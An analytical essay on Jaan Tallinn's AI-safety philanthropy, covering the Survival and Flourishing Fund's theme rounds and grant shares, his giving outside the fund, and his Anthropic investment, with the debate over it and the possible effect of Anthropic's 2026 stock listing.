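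Self-enhancement has the most direct link to extinction, because SFF hopes that more intelligent people could keep pace with AI instead of being replaced by it. SFF compares enhancement to inventions such as eyeglasses, antibiotics and paper. The round covers technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it.

Tallinn's doubts about brain implants apply here too, because he expects machines to become far too fast for people to match. Enhancement also takes time to develop, test and spread, while software can improve in weeks. Enhancement would be more useful after a successful pause, when people would have years to get better at deciding what to build next.

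The organisers planned to spend $6 million to $12 million on the three chosen themes. The low end of that range is about what the twelve evaluators spent in the 2025 round on everything outside the six AI groups, including biosecurity ($6.1 million). Tallinn also appears to have put roughly $34 million into the 2026 Main Round, so the themes would take between 15% and 26% of his combined funding for the year.

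Two of the themes had small precedents in what evaluators had already chosen. The 2025 grant to Compassion in Machine Learning, which concerned animal welfare, came entirely from the Freedom Track. The grants to Ovelle Bio and the Vitalism Charity Project were related to the self-enhancement theme, though fertility and longer lives aren't quite the same as greater intelligence. The organisers may therefore have been expanding an interest in animals and enhancement that some evaluators had already shown. They started something new with climate change, which had no obvious precedent.

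The specialist Recommenders can choose between a carbon capture project and a plan to restore wetlands, but they can't decide that slowing AI is more urgent than both. SFF planned to announce the results in November and pay the grants by March 2027.

The Speculators also affect how broad the grants can be. SFF has no specialist Speculators for the themes, so the people who screen AI applicants also screen animal charities. If they know little about animal welfare, good applicants may never reach the experts. But a Speculator can move an application from the Main Round to a theme where it seems to have a better chance. SFF reminded Speculators that the Tracks and Theme rounds might now support projects that an S-Process round would once have passed over, so the organisers changed the early screening as well as the choice of Recommenders.

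### How far the figures separate the two

In the Theme rounds, the breadth came from Tallinn and the organisers, who set aside money for each subject. The evaluators chose only among the applicants within it. In the ordinary rounds, the effects of the evaluators' judgement and the rounds' design are harder to separate, because a Recommender's choices affect the result only to the extent that Tallinn relies on them.

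MIRI's share of the round rose from 0.3% in 2024 to 4.7% in 2025 because of both evaluators' and organisers' decisions. The Freedom Recommenders increased MIRI's share of their own spending from 1.6% to 11.2%, and Tallinn increased the Freedom Recommenders' share of the round from 17% to 41%. MIRI would have received about 2.1% of the round if only the choices within each Track had changed, and about 0.7% if only the division of money between the Tracks had changed. The combined effect was much larger than either alone because the two changes multiply each other.

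The Recommenders' choices therefore explain between two-fifths and nine-tenths of the increase, depending on how much of the combined effect is attributed to them. This range assumes that Freedom Recommenders with less money would have cut every grant in proportion. If they had protected MIRI's grant and cut the others, their judgement would explain more of the increase.

Tallinn's change in how much he relied on each Track explains less of the "Other" grants. If he had divided the 2025 money according to the middle of each Track's planned range, and each Track had spent its share in the same proportions, the "Other" group would have received about 9.7% of the round instead of 11.2%. Most of those grants would have been made anyway, because the Recommenders wanted them. Halt groups would have received 2.4%, about half of their actual share. Tallinn's decision to exceed the plan therefore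 raised the share for groups seeking a pause more than the share for unrelated causes.

It isn't certain that Tallinn intended this. He may have increased the Freedom Track's budget because he wanted MIRI funded. He may equally have done so because he admired the general judgement of Mowshowitz, Watson or the anonymous third member. SFF could help clarify his reasons by publishing the curves he drew for the Recommenders at the start and end of the round. If he raised the Freedom Track's share only after seeing which grants it would fund, the grant to MIRI was largely his own choice.

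## Tallinn's giving outside the fund and his investments in AI companies

Jaan Tallinn makes some grants outside the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), so its tables cover only part of his giving. He also owns a stake in Anthropic, one of the companies he wants to stop training more powerful models. Looking only at his SFF grants could therefore give a misleading picture of how his giving and investments together affect AI.

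### The 2020–2024 pledge

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to giving at least a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024. He tied the minimum to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Muchoki reported in *Skype Co-founder Donates Bitcoin and Ethereum to UK AI Firm*, a summary of a 2020 Fortune article, that Tallinn then held most of his wealth in ether and bitcoin. If he had promised a fixed number of dollars, a crash could have left him unable to pay. His formula used ether's lowest price of the year, so even a one-day drop could lower that year's minimum.

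The table compares the pledge with the grants Tallinn reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* and in his overview for 2024.

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price of ether | $718.11 | $2,100.00 |
| Commitment (20,000 times that price) | $14.4M | $42M |
| Grants he reported | $22M | $51M |
| SFF's yearly total, all donors | $20M | $41M |

Tallinn exceeded the minimum by about half in 2021 and by about a fifth in 2024. In 2024 he also spent $2 million on administration and on software for philanthropy.

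Tallinn posted an overview of his giving every spring from 2021 to 2025, but he doesn't appear to have posted one covering his 2025 giving, the first year after the pledge ended. His only figures for that year are from April 2025, when he wrote that he had made more than $4 million of grants in the first quarter and had pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. That round eventually recommended more than $30 million. Some of the $4 million may have been Speculation Grants, so adding it to SFF's total could count the same money twice.

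### The money SFF doesn't list

SFF's rounds and its Initiative Committee distributed $40.6 million in 2024, and other Funders provided $1.4 million of that for the round on AI chips. This leaves about $39 million from Tallinn, $12 million less than he reported giving. By this count, SFF handled roughly three-quarters of his grant money.

Tallinn's own estimate was lower. He wrote on the forum LessWrong in 2025 that about half of his philanthropy was not on SFF's page. But if $39 million were half, he would have given about $78 million in 2024, far more than the $51 million he reported.

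He may have been thinking only of the S-Process rounds, which distributed $22.6 million of his money that year, or 44% of the $51 million. That fits well, although the critic he was answering had quoted SFF's yearly totals, which include the committee's grants. Or he may count money that hasn't reached its final recipient. His overviews cover only what he calls endpoint grants, and he wasn't sure how much of the $1.9 million he gave in 2021 to organisations that pass money on, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, belonged in that year's figure.

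Only a few of the outside gifts are public. Kahn (2020) reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn gave 350 ether in 2018 and 50 bitcoin in 2020 to Faculty AI, a London company in which he had also invested. The coins were worth almost $1 million when the article was published. His $1 million grant to Max Tegmark's research group in 2023 also began as his own decision. In 2021 he had a "substantial charitable project" under way, which he didn't describe or include in the year's total.

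Tallinn's support for institutions is better known than the amounts he gave them. TIME put him on its 2026 list of influential philanthropists partly for founding and funding the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*. He told Manifold that he had supported the team behind Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue, though that team has also received SFF grants.

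None of this explains where the unlisted $12 million went in 2024, and the gap matters most for the smallest categories of grants. SFF's main round that year recommended about $50,000 for groups openly seeking a halt to AI development. Such groups received between about 0.1% of Tallinn's giving, if none of the unlisted money went to them, and about 23%, if all of it did. There is no sign that they received anything close to all of it, but their small share of SFF's money doesn't prove that they received a small share of Tallinn's giving overall.

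Tallinn can give outside SFF and still trust its evaluators. In April 2022 he expected to report more outside giving later because, if ether held its price, the sums would be too large for the S-Process to handle by itself. By 2025 money was short instead, and Tallinn wrote that he was trying Matching Pledges because SFF's funds were getting "ridiculously contested".

### The investment in Anthropic

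In early 2021 Dario Amodei was seeking investors for Anthropic, his new AI company, and approached Tallinn among others, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led the first funding round, which Faisal puts at $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the second Funder in SFF's 2026 Main Round, also invested. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares about a year later.

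Tallinn deliberately didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board. He explained on Manifold that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute. He also said that each investor has had less say as the board has grown, and that he played no direct part in the company's decision to hold back its Mythos model. He doesn't think he can make any AI company do something it doesn't want to. Since he has so little influence over how careful Anthropic is, any good the investment does probably comes from the money he later gives away.

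Tallinn describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, which is roughly how he justifies the investments. He says that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have behaved similarly. He had earlier invested in DeepMind, which is now part of Google.

The LessWrong critic who thought Tallinn's policy priorities were too soft also objected to this policy. The critic argued that without Tallinn and Moskovitz, Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up, especially if the wider AI safety community had turned against it. The community would have lost the money and some influence over the company, but might have kept another competitor out of the race. The critic added that people can reasonably take an investment as an endorsement, and that an investor may later find it harder to criticise the company in public.

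Tallinn disagreed about the money. He was certain that Anthropic's founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, because prominent AI founders have no trouble attracting venture capital. He thought they preferred investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, his money may have given the founders some freedom, which is good or bad depending on how they used it.

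Tallinn was less certain about the endorsement. He thought it plausible that having investors known for their concern about AI had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. He had also hesitated at the time about signalling approval, and had discussed the investment with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Looking back, he didn't think the world would be obviously better if he had declined, though he acknowledged that the difference might not be visible yet.

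The critic suggested that Tallinn could at least publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers thinking of working there could take them into account. Tallinn replied that he could hardly remember worrying that a startup outside AI would do more harm than good. He thinks so many venture capitalists dismiss the danger from AI mainly because they almost never meet a company that could make the world worse. He didn't say whether he would publish such concerns in future.

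### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory and an early design for digital money, also had the chance to invest in Anthropic and turned it down. He mainly didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans and views on safety, or to take part in something he thought increased the risk of extinction. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

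Tallinn mentioned this refusal when he conceded that the usual criticism of his investing was fair under functional decision theory. On this theory, a person should choose as if setting the policy for everyone who reasons the same way. Dai replied that he hadn't relied on the theory and was very unsure how to apply it to people, whose decisions he thinks are only weakly linked. Tallinn apologised and explained that he uses the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts.

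Suppose ten investors who fear AI can each invest in a new AI company, and each can truthfully say that the company will find the money without him. If all ten invest for this reason, they may together give the company something it couldn't have got if all ten had declined, an effect that would be missed by judging each investment separately.

But the argument only works if the ten investors supply something that others can't. If Tallinn is right about venture capital, their cash isn't needed. Their reputation is harder to replace, because an engineer who fears AI might join a company that Tallinn backs but avoid one that has only ordinary venture capital. The policy criticism is therefore most convincing on recruitment, which Tallinn himself thinks his investment may have helped.

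### Why he might want to own AI shares

Tallinn gives two further reasons for his policy: his giving grows with his wealth, and AI shares should do well if AI progresses faster, which is when people need his donations more.

Suppose Tallinn can buy AI shares that will be worth $300 million if AI advances quickly and $100 million if it advances slowly, or ordinary shares that will be worth $200 million either way. If both outcomes are equally likely, the two investments have the same average value. Suppose also that each dollar he donates does $1 of good if AI advances slowly and $2 of good if it advances quickly. Donating the AI shares would then do $350 million of good on average, compared with $300 million for the ordinary shares.

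The comparison assumes that Tallinn can sell his AI shares in time. If AI advances quickly and he still holds shares he can't sell, they fund nothing in the case that matters most. The average for the AI shares then falls to $50 million, because only the slow case contributes. When another LessWrong user asked about this, Tallinn accepted the point, calling illiquidity a big constraint on his philanthropy and saying that investing in startups doesn't work too well as a plan if the time left is very short.

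The example also leaves out any harm from the investment itself. If buying the shares makes fast progress slightly more likely, he has to subtract that harm from the benefit, and his estimate depends again on how easily Anthropic could have raised the money without him.

### What the stock market listing could change

Tallinn has been able to give less than his paper wealth suggests. When the critic asked in 2025 why SFF hadn't distributed more, given his wealth, Tallinn blamed the difficulty of selling his shares, along with cryptocurrency prices.

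Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. The offering was worth $81 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*) and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Faisal writes that Tallinn's stake is reportedly worth about $18 billion. In an April interview with Tallinn on Manifold, Steve Hsu quoted an AI system's guess of $10 billion, which Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected. Both figures are weak evidence, but $18 billion is at least plausible, since it would mean he owns about 1.2% of the company.

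If the figure is right, selling 1% of his shares would raise about $180 million before tax, more than SFF distributed from 2019 to 2025. Selling 5% in one year would raise $900 million, more than double what Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave to AI safety in 2025. The main limit on his giving would then be the supply of good projects and people to judge them, rather than money. In 2022 he already doubted that the S-Process could handle sums much smaller than these.

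Tallinn may have to wait to sell his Anthropic shares. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and early investors often face similar limits, though it isn't clear what applies to Tallinn. The company joins the Nasdaq-100 share index on 21 December, according to *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026). Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares, which should make a large holding easier to sell. But the price could fall before he sells.

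Tallinn would be joined by much richer donors. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard. Sataua (2026) noted in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the October filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Even a small part of it would be far more than Tallinn has given. But the people who built Anthropic seem unlikely to fund campaigns to stop its work, so Tallinn could become more important to those campaigns even as his share of all AI safety funding shrinks.

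He hasn't described any plan for spending it all. When asked in 2025 whether he had an end game, given how soon he expects dangerous AI, Tallinn said he had none because his timelines were so uncertain. He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to spend it on.

### Whether the investment casts doubt on his warnings

Someone who warns that AI may kill everyone while owning billions of dollars of AI shares invites suspicion. In its report on Tallinn's December interview, the BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, while others see dire predictions as hype for the product, according to Dina.

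Tallinn began giving money to prevent extinction from AI more than a decade before Anthropic existed, which is evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to help the company. He also welcomed the US government's block on an Anthropic model, which would be odd for an investor who cared mainly about the share price.

It is harder to tell whether a moratorium would cost Tallinn money. Investors presumably value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion partly because they expect it to build much stronger models, so a ban on training them could lower its valuation. But Tallinn would let companies keep selling their existing models. Anthropic is among the leaders, so a freeze could also protect its position and save it the cost of the next training run.

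Dai's worry about bias is more useful here than a general accusation of insincerity, because a shareholder could sincerely fear extinction and still judge a company he has invested in too kindly. In April Tallinn praised Anthropic's restraint over Mythos and thought the company was probably run more by consensus than its rivals. He may be right about both, but owning shares could affect judgements like these.

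The investment also fits Tallinn's view that competition forces every AI company to race and only governments can stop it, because one investor's refusal would then change very little. It fits less well with his account of why Demis Hassabis's plan for a safe lead became unworkable. He says Anthropic was one of the companies that made it so, and he helped to fund Anthropic, even if other investors would have done so without him.

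Pollard reports that, according to a spokesperson, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't benefit personally. Tallinn isn't known to have done the same, and his pledge has ended, so for now the only assurances that he'll spend the proceeds on safety are his word and his record of giving more than he promised. His $51 million of grants in 2024 would be less than 0.3% of an $18 billion stake, but that comparison is unfair to him because he couldn't readily sell the shares that year, and it will be fairer once he can.
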